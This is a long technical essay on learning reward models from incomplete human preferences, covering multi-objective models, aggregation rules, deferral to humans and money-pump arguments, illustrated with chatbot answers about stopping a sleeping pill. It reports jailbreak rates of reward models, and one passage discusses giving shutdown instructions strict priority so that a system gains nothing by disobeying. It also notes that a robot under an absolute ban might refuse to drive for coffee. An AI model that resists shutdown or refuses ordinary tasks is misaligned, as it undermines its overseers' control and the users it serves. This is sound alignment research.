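Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume that a person privately weights several objectives, adds them up and chooses between trajectories based on the totals, with some noise. They prove that the number of comparisons needed to estimate the weights grows in proportion to the number of objectives and quadruples each time the permitted error halves. But their proofs require each trajectory's score on every objective to be known. If those scores are unknown, binary choices provide information only about the weighted total, which countless combinations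 of objectives and weights can produce.

Cherukuri and Lala then estimate a range of acceptable weights by fitting the model to different subsets of the data. If one fixed weighting produced all the labels, the estimates would differ only through sampling error, so the width of the range would reflect how little data there was, not how much the person left undecided. Their definition of success doesn't rule this out, because it only requires every estimated weighting to be close to an acceptable one, and a single correct estimate meets that requirement. The method would also produce a weighting for the rater in the example, who has accepted none.

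A more direct approach is to ask about each criterion separately, such as which answer is more helpful and which is more cautious. Drago and colleagues cite several projects that do this, including Safe RLHF, which collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each set of labels trains an ordinary reward model with a loss that is convex in the score gap, and each resulting utility corresponds to a named criterion. This avoids both the local optima and the rotations, and it is probably the best choice for a team that already knows which criteria matter. However, annotators must answer more questions per pair, and the method can't reveal a criterion that nobody thought to ask about.

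Separate labels also don't show whether a conflict between criteria leaves the person undecided. The third rater in the previous section, who accepts a limited range of exchange rates, prefers A to D, while the original rater finds them incomparable. Asked about each criterion separately, both would say that A is more helpful and D more cautious. An engineer who treated every such conflict as incomparability would therefore be wrong about the third rater. The engineer could distinguish the two raters by asking a single overall question with an "incomparable" button.

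Drago and colleagues also describe a method by Ni Mu and colleagues that gives the person a numerical weighting and asks which option they prefer under it. These preferences can reveal the separate utilities, but someone who can't compare helpfulness with caution may find it hard to say which option is better when helpfulness gets 70% of the weight.

### Hidden differences between annotators

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's labels but that the learning system doesn't observe, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they used. An ordinary reward model averages over hidden context. According to Drago and colleagues' summary of the result, the model ranks outcomes by their Borda count, which is equivalent to ranking them by their average chance of winning against the others. If half the annotators judge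 the four chatbot answers only by helpfulness and half only by caution, C wins two thirds of its comparisons on average, A and B half, and D one third, which gives a complete ranking that neither group holds.

The 2023 method instead predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. In this example, A would score 10 with half the annotators and 0 with the other half, while C would score 4 with both. The engineer can see from the spread that A is controversial. But B has the same distribution as A, because the annotators who give A a 10 give B a 0 and vice versa. A′ also has this distribution, because everyone scores it the same as A. The engineer therefore can't use the distributions alone to tell a pair that divides people completely from a pair that everyone finds equal.

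Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, address this by learning a set of complete reward functions, so that the scores one group would give stay together. They don't need to know which annotator belongs to which group. Their algorithm works on a large pool of candidate reward functions:

1. Put all the recorded preferences in a random order.
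2. Go through them one at a time, keeping only the candidates that rank the current pair correctly. If none does, keep them all.
3. Stop when one candidate is left or the preferences run out, and copy a remaining candidate into a new pool.
4. Repeat with new random orders until the new pool is full, add small random changes to the candidates, and start again.

If some annotators preferred A to C and others preferred C to A, no candidate can satisfy both preferences, so the one that comes first in the shuffle determines which candidates are kept. Over many shuffles, the pool keeps some candidates that rank A above C and some that rank C above A. Different functions would then rank A and B in opposite orders, but each would give A and A′ equal scores.

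The algorithm's theory assumes that the labels contain no errors, in which case the best policy for each group is always among those that no other policy beats on the recorded preferences. This guarantee no longer holds when there are errors, because the algorithm treats a mistaken label like any other preference and may keep a policy only because it matches the mistake.

Better optimisation also can't reveal whether pooled forced choices come from people who disagree with one another or from people who are each undecided. The algorithm would return a varied set of functions in both cases, but the appropriate response may differ. The engineer could offer two versions of the chatbot to people who disagree, but undecided people haven't asked for either version.

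| Method | What people provide | What it can recover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective Bradley–Terry | One of four answers per pair | The total, and how strongly utilities conflict | Names, conflict scale and, for three or more utilities, rotations |
| Gaussian-process choice learning | The options worth keeping from each menu | The ordering, and a set of utilities that represents it | Ties, names and the sizes of gaps |
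| Unknown internal weighting | A winner for each pair | The weights, if the objectives' scores are known | The separate objectives; whether the person has a weighting |
| Labels for each criterion | A winner on each criterion | Each named utility | Unlisted criteria; whether a conflict leaves the person undecided |
| Distributional preference learning | A winner for each pair | How widely each answer's score varies | Which scores belong together |
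| Pareto-optimal preference learning (Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues) | A winner for each pair | A set of reward functions for different groups | Whether people disagree or are each undecided |

### Tests on language models

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the last two methods in the table on reward models built from Llama-2-7b, Meta's 2023 language model. Annotators had judged some of the human preference comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, but the reward models weren't given this information. The researchers measured accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons and the jailbreak rate, which is how often a reward model favours a harmful answer to a prompt where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. In the table, "pessimistic" means that the system uses a score near the bottom of an answer's range instead of the average.

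| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on all the data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary, trained on harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Distributional (categorical version), average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (categorical version), pessimistic | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Set of reward functions, average | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Set of reward functions, pessimistic | 15.0% | 65.7% |

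Learning a set of functions reduced the jailbreak rate but lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points. The pessimistic distributional model did slightly better on both measures, so this test gives little reason to prefer a set of functions for single chatbot answers. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues expect the set to matter more for sequences of decisions, where the same group may lose out repeatedly. Producing a set takes fairly little compute, since the method changes only the last layer of an existing reward model and runs in under an hour on one high-end processor.

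Those annotators had to pick a winner. The experiments on the two methods that do use incomparability relied on simulated labels. Drago and colleagues took theirs from a synthetic expert, and both papers on Gaussian processes generated choices from known utilities. None of these experiments combines a language model with "incomparable" labels from people.

Such a test might need a lot of data. Nielsen and Rigotti found a 3% rate of "I don't know" answers for simple gambles. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would produce only 3,000 "incomparable" labels, and in the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model the separate utilities can be inferred only from how those labels are distributed. The share would probably be higher for chatbot answers, and an engineer could raise it further by choosing pairs that seem to conflict. But according to the bound of Drago and colleagues, a larger share also allows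 a larger error if training stops at a local optimum.

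## Turning an incomplete ordering into a choice or a ranking

The rater of the sleeping-pill answers put C, the general outline, above D, the vaguer one, and ranked no other pair among the original four. How much more information a system needs depends on what it has to produce. In best-of-n selection, a chatbot drafts n answers and sends one, so it only needs a maximal answer, one that no other draft beats. A, B and C all qualify. A leaderboard needs a full ranking, so someone has to settle the five pairs that the rater left open. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every sampled answer, and the gaps between the numbers affect what the system learns, so someone also has to decide how much better each answer is than the next.

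### Ranking from the ordering alone

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every incomplete ordering has a linear extension, a complete ranking that keeps all its strict rankings. For a finite list, you can build one by repeatedly removing any answer that no remaining answer beats and giving it the next place. Such an answer exists at each step because the strict rankings contain no cycles. In 1968 Bengt Hansson proved a version that keeps equal outcomes tied, so A and its rewording A′ can share a place. Kotaro Suzumura later showed that even judgements that are not transitive have such a ranking if no cycle among them contains a strict preference. An engineer can therefore apply the procedure to raw labels after checking them for such cycles.

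The theorem gives no reason to prefer one extension to another. The four answers have twelve possible extensions, including A, B, C, D and C, D, B, A. A program that returns the first one it finds may put A on top only because A came first in the file.

Averaging over all the extensions removes this arbitrariness. Across the twelve, C has an average position of 1.67, A and B 2.5 each, and D 3.33, so the ranking is C, then A and B tied, then D. C's average is always better than D's because C is above D in every extension. But C ranks above A and B only because D is on the list, and all three would tie without it. An engineer could also lift A above C by adding two poorer versions of A that nobody would ever send.

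Average rank is hard to compute exactly. Twenty answers that form ten separate ranked pairs have about 2.4 quadrillion linear extensions. Counting the extensions of an arbitrary ordering is #P-complete, so no known efficient algorithm handles every case. A program can instead estimate the averages from a random sample of extensions.

Sorting the answers into layers takes much less computation. The top layer contains every answer that no other answer beats, the next contains every answer that is unbeaten once the top layer is removed, and so on. Here A, B and C are in the top layer and D is in the second. This method also keeps every strict ranking, but it places A above D without any judgement from the rater. Building the layers from the bottom, starting with the answers that beat nothing, puts C alone on top and A, B and D together below it. New answers can also change the order of old ones.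 If the chatbot adds E, which scores 5 on both criteria, C drops to the second layer and falls below A.

### Combining several utilities into one score

Scores on several utilities allow other rules. The table applies some of them to helpfulness and caution.

| Answer | Sum | Sum with caution tripled | Lower of the two scores | Lower score after adding 5 to caution | Twice the lower score plus the higher |
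|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The sum ranks A and B first, then C, then D. Tripling the caution scores changes the order to B, C, D, A. A weighted sum keeps every strict ranking in the incomplete ordering as long as every weight is above zero, but the weights have no meaning until someone fixes the units of the scores.

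The scale of a learned reward can depend on how much annotators happen to agree. Suppose one Bradley–Terry model scores helpfulness and another scores caution, and the two scores are added. In each model, a wider gap between two options means that annotators choose the higher-scoring one more reliably. If they agree more about caution, its scores spread out further, and caution counts for more in the sum even though no one decided that it should.

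Rescaling each criterion to run from 0 to 1 on the current menu makes the ranking depend on the menu. With only A, C and D available, the rescaled scores add up to 1 for A and 1.14 for C, so C wins. Adding B widens the range of both criteria, and A then beats C by 1 to 0.8.

Weighted sums can also miss good answers. No weights put C first, although no other answer beats it, because C lies below the straight line from A to B on a chart of helpfulness against caution. Drago and colleagues note that linear weights recover the full Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats, when that front is convex, meaning that it has no inward dents like the one at C.

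The worst-case rule scores each answer by its lowest utility. It ranks C first, then D, then A and B tied. The rule can tie two answers that the incomplete ordering ranks strictly. For example, an answer with utilities of 4 and 9 ranks above one with 4 and 4, but both have a lowest utility of 4. Breaking ties by the sum of the utilities restores the strict ranking.

The worst-case rule depends on even more arbitrary choices than the sum does. Adding 5 to every caution score leaves the order of the sums unchanged but changes the worst-case ranking to A, C, D, B. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so an engineer who takes the lower of two learned rewards has to set both zero points by some other means. The rule's advantage is that, with suitable scaling, it can pick any unbeaten answer. If all the scores are positive, dividing each utility by the chosen answer's score on it gives that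 answer a score of 1 on every utility. Any rival whose lowest score is then at least 1 must match or beat it on every utility.

The sum and the worst case belong to one family. Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, describe it for two scores a and b as the generalised mean

M_p = ((aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lower score. For the four answers, any p from about 0.76 to 1 gives the same ranking as the sum, and any p below about 0.58 gives the same ranking as the worst case. Between those values, the ranking is C, then A and B tied, then D. The rater has said nothing that favours one value of p over another.

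*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes two further compromises, which researchers have used to treat several people fairly. The generalised Gini rule sorts an answer's utilities and gives the lowest ones the most weight, as in the last column of the table. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities and takes a root, which gives their geometric mean. Tripling every caution score triples every product of the two scores, so it cannot change the Nash ranking. But moving the zero point can change it, and any two answers that score zero on caution tie, however much they differ in helpfulness.

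Vamplew and colleagues stress that when a system acts over many steps, a non-linear rule must apply to the accumulated rewards, not to each step's reward. Suppose the rule takes the lower of two scores, and a robot earns 1 for speed on its first step, 1 for safety on its second, and nothing else. Applying the rule to each step and adding the results gives 0, but applying it to the two totals gives 1.

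"Train for the worst case" is also ambiguous when a chatbot picks its answers at random. If the engineer takes the lower of the two average scores, flipping a coin between A and B gets 5 and always sending C gets 4, which favors the coin flip. If the engineer instead averages each answer's lower score, the coin flip gets 0 and C still gets 4, which favors C.

The choice of rule also depends on how the engineer obtained the utilities. If three or more utilities come from the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, only their total is certain. An equal-weight sum is therefore safe to use, but the worst-case rule may protect a mixture of criteria that nobody cares about.

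### Priority and voting

A lexicographic rule puts the utilities in order of priority and uses each one only to break ties on those before it. Putting helpfulness first gives the ranking A, C, D, B, and putting caution first gives B, C, D, A. The rule keeps every strict ranking and doesn't depend on the utilities' scales, but C can't come first under either priority.

The lower-priority utilities also have almost no influence when scores are continuous, because exact ties are rare. Treating small gaps as ties can produce cycles. Suppose drafts P, Q and R score 0, 0.8 and 1.6 for helpfulness and 2, 1 and 0 for caution, and helpfulness has priority but gaps below 1 count as ties. Then P beats Q and Q beats R on caution, while R beats P on helpfulness. Rounding helpfulness to whole numbers prevents cycles, but the ranking then depends on where the rounding boundaries fall.

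Strict priority makes more sense for a clear instruction, and Benavoli and colleagues propose it for an instruction to shut down. If obeying only earned a bonus, the bonus would have to exceed anything the system could gain by disobeying, and that amount grows with the number of tasks. Giving the instruction priority removes the need to set a bonus. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that vaguer priorities cause problems. For example, driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot with an absolute ban on killing might refuse to drive to get coffee.

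We could also treat each utility as a voter. In a majority vote between helpfulness and caution, C beats D by two to nothing and every other pair ties, so the vote adds nothing to the rater's own judgements. A Borda count does produce a ranking. It gives an answer one point for each answer it beats on each utility, so C gets 4 points, A and B get 3 each, and D gets 2. The ranking doesn't depend on the utilities' scales, but it does depend on which answers are being compared. If the chatbot adds answers E and F, which score 5 and 5.5 on both criteria, A and B rise to 5 points and overtake C, which stays at 4.

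Voting also requires a reason to treat these particular utilities as the voters. The three rankings built earlier from a path cover of the graph represent the same ordering as helpfulness and caution. If those three rankings are the voters, a Borda count puts A first, B and C joint second, and D last. A beats B only because the third ranking had to list one before the other.

### What each rule gives up

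| Rule | Ranking | Keeps every strict ranking? | Depends on scales? | Can a new option reorder two others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | C, A = B, D | yes | no | yes |
| Layers from the top | A = B = C, D | yes | no | yes |
| Equal-weight sum | A = B, C, D | yes | yes | no |
| Worst case | C, D, A = B | only with a tie-break | yes | no |
| Helpfulness first | A, C, D, B | yes | no | no |
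| Borda count | C, A = B, D | yes | no | yes |

Only the priority rule has the preferred answer in all of the last three columns, and a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 explains why. The theorem covers rules that combine finitely many utilities over at least three outcomes into a complete, transitive ranking, whatever the scores are. If such a rule also keeps every ranking on which the utilities agree, uses only the order of the scores on each utility, and ranks each pair independently of the other options, then a single utility must decide every pair that it ranks strictly. Avoiding this requires treating the scales of the scores as meaningful, letting the ranking depend on the menu, or accepting an incomplete ordering.

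Which of these drawbacks matters least depends on the use. Dependence on the set of options is a nuisance for a leaderboard, because a new entrant can reverse the order of two others, but it is less of a problem for a single choice from a fixed list. Training requires numerical scores, so a sum or a worst case is the natural choice there, and the main task is to justify the scales.

An engineer can at least check whether a conclusion holds under other rules. *MoMHa* (2026) presents a method for optimising the software around a language model for accuracy, safety and token use. Its main score multiplies accuracy by safety and divides by the logarithm of the number of tokens. After reviewers asked whether the method's lead depended on that formula, *MoMHa* ranked all 14 variants again under five other rules, including weighted sums and a count of dominance relations. The method stayed first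 on synthetic tasks under every rule. On real-world tasks its lowest rank was third, under the dominance count, where two of its own variants ranked above it. The same check on the four chatbot answers would show that only C's place above D does not depend on the rule.

### Results from training language models

Tu and colleagues used the worst-case rule to train chatbots for emotional support and price negotiation. For each turn of a conversation, they sampled eight replies, and a language model scored each reply on task progress and emotional quality. They ranked the replies by the lower of the two scores, breaking ties by the sum, and then trained with direct preference optimisation, using the top reply as the preferred one and the bottom reply as the rejected one.

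In the emotional-support test, on 406 turns from new conversations, the results were:

| Average score | Supervised model | After worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Emotional quality | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Lower of the two | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Gap between the two | 0.26 | 0.16 |

In negotiation, where training started from a model that was already more balanced, the lower score rose only from 0.58 to 0.66. These figures show that a worst-case rule can improve both objectives at once, but not that it works better than a sum, because the comparison is with models that had no such training. Picking the best of eight replies by the sum of their two scores might also have raised both. The same model judged the results and chose the training pairs, which favours the trained chatbot.

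*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of combining objectives when training language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. The methods included a fixed weighted sum and smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, a softened worst-case rule. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the weighted sum still reduced accuracy, but seven of the other methods, including smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, improved all three objectives. Accuracy fell on all but one of the larger models, those with seven or eight billion parameters.

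The worst-case approach did better than the sum on one small model and no better on the other. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of rule, so an engineer would have to test both.

Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a formula for a small training step:

change in average utility ≈ step size × covariance between that utility and the combined score.

A utility rises if answers with high combined scores also tend to score well on it, and falls if they tend to score badly. Suppose the chatbot currently sends A, B, C and D equally often, so it averages 4.25 on both criteria.

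| Combined score | Covariance with helpfulness | Covariance with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Sum with caution tripled | −22.3 | 27.8 |
| Lower of the two scores | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Training on the sum with caution's weight tripled makes the chatbot less helpful from the first step. Training on each answer's lower score reduces both averages, because it moves the chatbot towards C, which scores only 4 on each criterion. A rater who never wants a lopsided answer would still welcome that change. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, however, both averages rose, probably because some of the sampled replies were good on both objectives.

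Lu and Jiang also use the formula to adjust the weights, raising an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. On the mathematics problems, final accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 35.8% under fixed weights. Accuracy still fell 10 percentage points from its peak, compared with 15 under fixed weights, so the method reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

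### Keeping every acceptable answer

A system can also return a set of options instead of ranking them. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules for choosing the set. Maximality keeps every option that no available option beats, which here means A, B and C. E-admissibility, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps every option that comes first on at least one utility. If the utilities are helpfulness and caution, it keeps only A and B. Another set of utilities for the same ordering, such as all mixtures of the square roots of helpfulness and caution, would also keep C.

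Maximality is safer when an engineer trusts only the ordering, because it never discards an answer based on arbitrary scores. E-admissibility can narrow the list further, but using it requires a reason to trust the particular utilities.

Both rules let a program work in batches. Benavoli and colleagues point out that applying either rule to part of a menu, and then to the survivors plus the rest, gives the same result as applying it to the whole menu. A chatbot could therefore draft 1,000 answers in ten batches, keep the unbeaten ones from each, and compare only those. Average rank lacks this property. It picks C alone from all four answers, but if it first picks C from A, C and D, and C is then compared with B, the two tie.

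Vamplew and colleagues distinguish between training one policy for a known way of combining objectives and training several policies to choose among later. The second approach suits people who can't state their trade-offs in advance but can recognise a result they like. In one example they cite, an agent watches a person's reaction and, if the person seems displeased, apologises and switches to another policy it has already learned. Training a separate policy for every trade-off takes a lot of compute for large models, so another group fine-tuned one copy of a model per objective and blended the copies' parameters when the model was used. Vamplew and colleagues warn that most algorithms of this kind are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use two to four.

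Choosing which policies to keep is a separate problem, because evenly spaced weights may not produce evenly spaced behaviour. In the chatbot example, moving the weight on helpfulness from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the best answer from B to A, but changes entirely above or below that range have no effect. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights so that the solutions spread evenly along the Pareto front. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a portfolio of policies that stays close to the best available under many different rules for combining objectives. They also reduce the computation needed for non-linear rules, such as the worst case, by replacing each training problem with a series of ordinary weighted-sum problems.

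### Choosing at random, keeping the status quo or saying nothing

A chatbot that has to send one answer from a set could draw one at random. Picking evenly among A, B and C never sends a beaten answer, but it gives a third of users a full schedule for stopping the drug with no warning about the risks. The odds also depend on whether the program counts similar answers separately. If A′ is added as a fourth answer, half the users get some version of that schedule. If the chatbot instead draws a random linear extension and sends its top answer, it sends C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each.

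Shapira and colleagues set the odds less arbitrarily. They learn many reward functions, so that the share of functions preferring one answer to another matches the share of annotators who do. A system can then sample a policy in proportion to those shares, or show the user several good answers. This is a sensible way to reflect a divided population, but if each person is undecided, there are no settled views for the odds to represent. Some researchers want agents to choose at random for a different reason, which concerns how agents behave over time. The next section discusses it.

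Another option is to keep the status quo unless an alternative is better. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that people do this when they can't rank two options. A chatbot can follow the same rule by holding one draft and replacing it only when a new draft beats it. One pass through the list is enough to end on a maximal answer. If a draft that the chatbot passed over beat the final one, then by transitivity it would also have beaten the draft the chatbot held at the time, and the chatbot would have switched to it.

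The weakness of Bewley's rule is that its outcome depends so much on the starting point. The chatbot moves to C if it starts from D, but stays where it is if it starts from A or B. This dependence is easier to defend when there is an independent reason to favor the status quo, such as a patient already tolerating a treatment, than when the status quo is just the draft that a program happened to write first.

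Saying nothing is rarely neutral either. A blank reply scores 0 for both helpfulness and caution, so all four answers, including D, beat it. The rater can reasonably decline to rank A and B, but if the chatbot declines to answer, that is another outcome the rater can compare with the others.

### When to ask a person

A system can also hand the decision to a person. Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that has found a possible replacement for the status quo. The robot can make the change at once, do nothing, or defer to a person, who allows or blocks the change. They assume the person allows the change only if it is better than the status quo, as in Bewley's rule.

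With several utilities, deferring is "dominated" if acting at once or doing nothing gives a better list of average scores. Benavoli and colleagues' Proposition 5 has four cases:

| Does the person make mistakes? | Is the robot uncertain about the person's utilities? | Is deferring dominated? |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | never |
| yes | no | always |
| no | yes | never |
| yes | yes | depends on the case |

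If C replaces D and the robot knows that C is better, deferring to a person who makes no mistakes leads to C, just as acting does. If the person wrongly blocks the change 10% of the time, deferring averages 3.9 on both criteria, while acting gets 4. If the robot is uncertain whether a change is better, it has a reason to ask, because a person who makes no mistakes will block harmful changes.

A robot also has to represent its uncertainty before it can act on it. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility, Benavoli and colleagues found that a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred to the person. Ordinary reward models also produce a single estimate, so an engineer who wants a robot to defer would have to add a measure of uncertainty.

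Benavoli and colleagues say that their results hold when one action is strictly better than the other. Without this restriction, acting at once can dominate deferring, even when the person makes no mistakes and the robot is uncertain. Suppose the change's effect on each of two utilities is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Acting at once gains 1 on each utility, on average. With only one utility, deferring would gain about 1.08, because the person would block the harmful changes. With two, deferring gains only about 0.91 on each, because the person also blocks the 27% of changes that help on one utility and hurt on the other. The proof compares averages on each utility separately, as if the person could always take the higher score on both.

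The default causes this loss. If the person instead allows every change that isn't worse than the status quo, deferring gains about 1.01 on each utility, slightly more than acting. In general, a person who makes no mistakes and allows only improvements can never do worse than the status quo on any utility, but may do worse than letting the robot act. A person who blocks only changes for the worse can never do worse than letting the robot act, but may end up below the status quo on some utility. The first default suits changes that are hard to reverse, and the second suits low-stakes decisions where the main concern is blocking useful changes.

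Asking also takes time and attention. Benavoli and colleagues find that, in the version with one utility, a robot certain of the person's utility never defers if there is even a small penalty for communicating. They expect a robot to defer more often when it has to learn several utilities, because several are harder to estimate than one.

Asking a person works best when they know something the system does not. A user whose doctor is supervising the change might reasonably want A, while a user who is about to stop the drug alone might be better off with B. Asking the original rater to choose between A and B again would only produce the same answer, that neither is better.

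## Sequences of choices under an incomplete ordering

A system that chooses once is safe if it picks a maximal answer, but one that makes several choices in a row can still end up worse off than it began. Suppose a chatbot follows the rater's ordering of the sleeping-pill answers and holds C, the general outline (4 for helpfulness and 4 for caution). Another program offers to swap C for A, the full schedule (10 and 0), and the chatbot accepts because neither is better. The program then offers to swap A for D, the vaguer outline (3 and 3), and the chatbot accepts for the same reason. It now holds D, although it could have kept C, which scores higher on both criteria.

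The chatbot prefers C to D, so it would pay a small fee to get C back. The program could then repeat the swaps and collect another fee each time. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and some philosophers use money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

### Permitted losses and forced losses

The chatbot could have refused either swap without going against its preferences. Someone who strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x is in a worse position, because they will pay for each swap around the cycle and can stop only by refusing something they prefer.

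Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. The agent is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. The chatbot is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

The status-quo rule from the previous section, which keeps the current draft unless a new one is better, would have stopped the chatbot from giving up C. But it fails if the chatbot starts with D and can get C only by accepting A first. A is not better than D, so the chatbot refuses it and is never offered C.

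### Choosing among whole plans

A simple fix is to never settle for an option worse than one already turned down. After swapping C for A, the chatbot may keep A, but it may not take D, which is worse than C. It can apply the same idea to future offers. If it holds D and knows that accepting A will lead to an offer of C, it should not settle for D.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley combined both ideas in the "Caprice Rule", in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends with an outcome that is at least as good according to every utility function and better according to at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

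Under this rule, the chatbot may swap A for D if it never had the chance to keep C, but not if it did. Some philosophers think it is irrational for a choice between the same two options to depend on the past. An engineer may not mind, because a program can easily store a plan or a list of rejected options.

Petersen gives a formal version called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and a plan says what it will do in every situation it might reach. At each choice, the agent takes two steps:

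1. It discards every plan that another available plan beats, along with any plan equal to a discarded one.
2. If several plans remain, it discards those that a better plan had already beaten earlier in the tree.

When the program offers D in exchange for A, the first step keeps both, because C is no longer available. The second step discards D, because C beat it at the start.

Petersen proves results for several ways of planning ahead:

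| How the agent plans | What Petersen proves |
|---|---|
| Looks only at the current offer | With no uncertainty, its preferences never force a loss, even without the second step |
| Chooses a plan from here on, and reconsiders at each choice | It never follows a plan worse than another available one, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Predicts its own later choices and works backwards | The same, without that condition on chances |

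An agent that picks a good plan at the start and sticks to it avoids such losses by construction. Petersen shows that the agent that works backwards can miss a sure gain if it skips the second step.

The results don't require transitive preferences, only that no cycle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference. They assume the agent's preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree. For the uncertain cases, Petersen also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities and that a set of utility functions represents its preferences. Within those limits, the money pump shows that an agent can lose by treating each offer separately, not that incomplete preferences themselves cause losses.

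### The argument that agents will complete their preferences

In the essay "Why Subagents?", AI alignment researcher John Wentworth defended incomplete preferences, arguing that an agent with such preferences resembles a committee whose members each maximise a utility function and can each veto a trade. The committee seemed impossible to exploit, even though no single utility function described it. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, later persuaded Wentworth that the members would do better by signing a contract, and Wentworth and Lorell set out the argument.

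Their example is about two people choosing a pizza, but the argument also works for the chatbot if helpfulness and caution each have a veto. Suppose the chatbot starts with D half the time, and another program offers it A. The other half of the time, it starts with A, and the program offers it C. Each time, it gets only one offer. There are four possible policies:

| Policy | Final answers | Average helpfulness | Average caution | Complete ranking it matches |
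|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | half D, half A | 6.5 | 1.5 | none |
| Accept only A for D | always A | 10 | 0 | A, C, D |
| Accept only C for A | half D, half C | 3.5 | 3.5 | C, D, A |
| Accept both offers | half A, half C | 7 | 2 | C, A, D |

The vetoes lead to the first policy. The caution veto blocks the swap from D to A, and the helpfulness veto blocks the swap from A to C. Without these vetoes, the chatbot accepts both offers. It then sends A as often as before and C as often as it previously sent D, so both averages rise by half a point.

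The contract needs adjusting if one offer is more common than the other. If the chatbot starts with A 80% of the time, accepting both offers would lower average helpfulness from 8.6 to 5.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If helpfulness loses its veto with probability 1/4, the chatbot still ends with A 80% of the time and gets C instead of D in the other 20%. Average helpfulness then rises from 8.6 to 8.8, and average caution from 0.6 to 0.8.

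Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. In the first section, this same pattern prevented any single score from recording the rater's ordering. Preferences without this pattern can be described by a utility function. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves to more complete ones.

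Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several gaps in the argument. The committee members must agree on how likely each offer is, and every relevant offer must have some chance of occurring. The argument also assumes that the members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell think this combination is realistic when a designer or a training process sets an agent's preferences in advance.

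Thornley replied that an agent that foresees the offers gains nothing from the contract, because the Caprice Rule already forbids refusing both. An agent that does not foresee them won't notice that it has lost anything, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth answered that an agent can care about the future without knowing which trades will come. Thornley responded by treating uncertain offers as gambles and applying the same rule to them.

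The table supports Thornley on this point, because even a chatbot that doesn't know which offer it will get can see that accepting both is better than refusing both. But it also supports part of Wentworth's case. The three remaining policies match the three linear extensions of the ordering of A, C and D, so whichever one the chatbot adopts, it will act in this situation as if it had a complete ranking.

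Training could still push an agent towards complete preferences, and Thornley accepts that this may be an obstacle. Whether completing them helps the agent depends on the offers it gets. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of the improved answer A⁺, and the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of an improved B. However often the agent picks A, half the time it misses an improved version of the answer it chose, so a fixed preference between A and B would not help. A fixed preference would help if one kind of offer were more common.

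Petersen points out that a single agent with a gap in its ordering has no members to bargain with each other. A commenter replied that a single agent could notice the same gains. This is true of the contract above, because the ordering alone ranks C above D. But the representation still matters, because a committee with numerical utilities can also agree to changes that the ordering doesn't support, such as replacing C with the coin flip between A and B from earlier sections.

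### How far past choices settle later ones

Petersen calls it "trammelling" when earlier choices narrow later ones until the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. Wentworth argued in the comments that Dynamic Strong Maximality moves all the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan.

Petersen answers that we should look at all the options the agent was willing to choose, not only the one it chose. If a mule can't compare hay with water and walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was also willing to walk towards the water. Likewise, an agent that picks B from A, A⁺ and B may pick A⁺ the next time it has the same options. This is a good reason not to infer a preference from one choice. It is less reassuring to someone who has to live with a single long-running system,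 because they care about what it does after it has picked a plan.

Unforeseen offers can cause trammelling even in Petersen's sense. Suppose the chatbot knows only about C and A, and chooses A. If someone then unexpectedly offers D, the chatbot has to refuse, or it will end up with something worse than C. It now reliably keeps A over D, although the two are incomparable.

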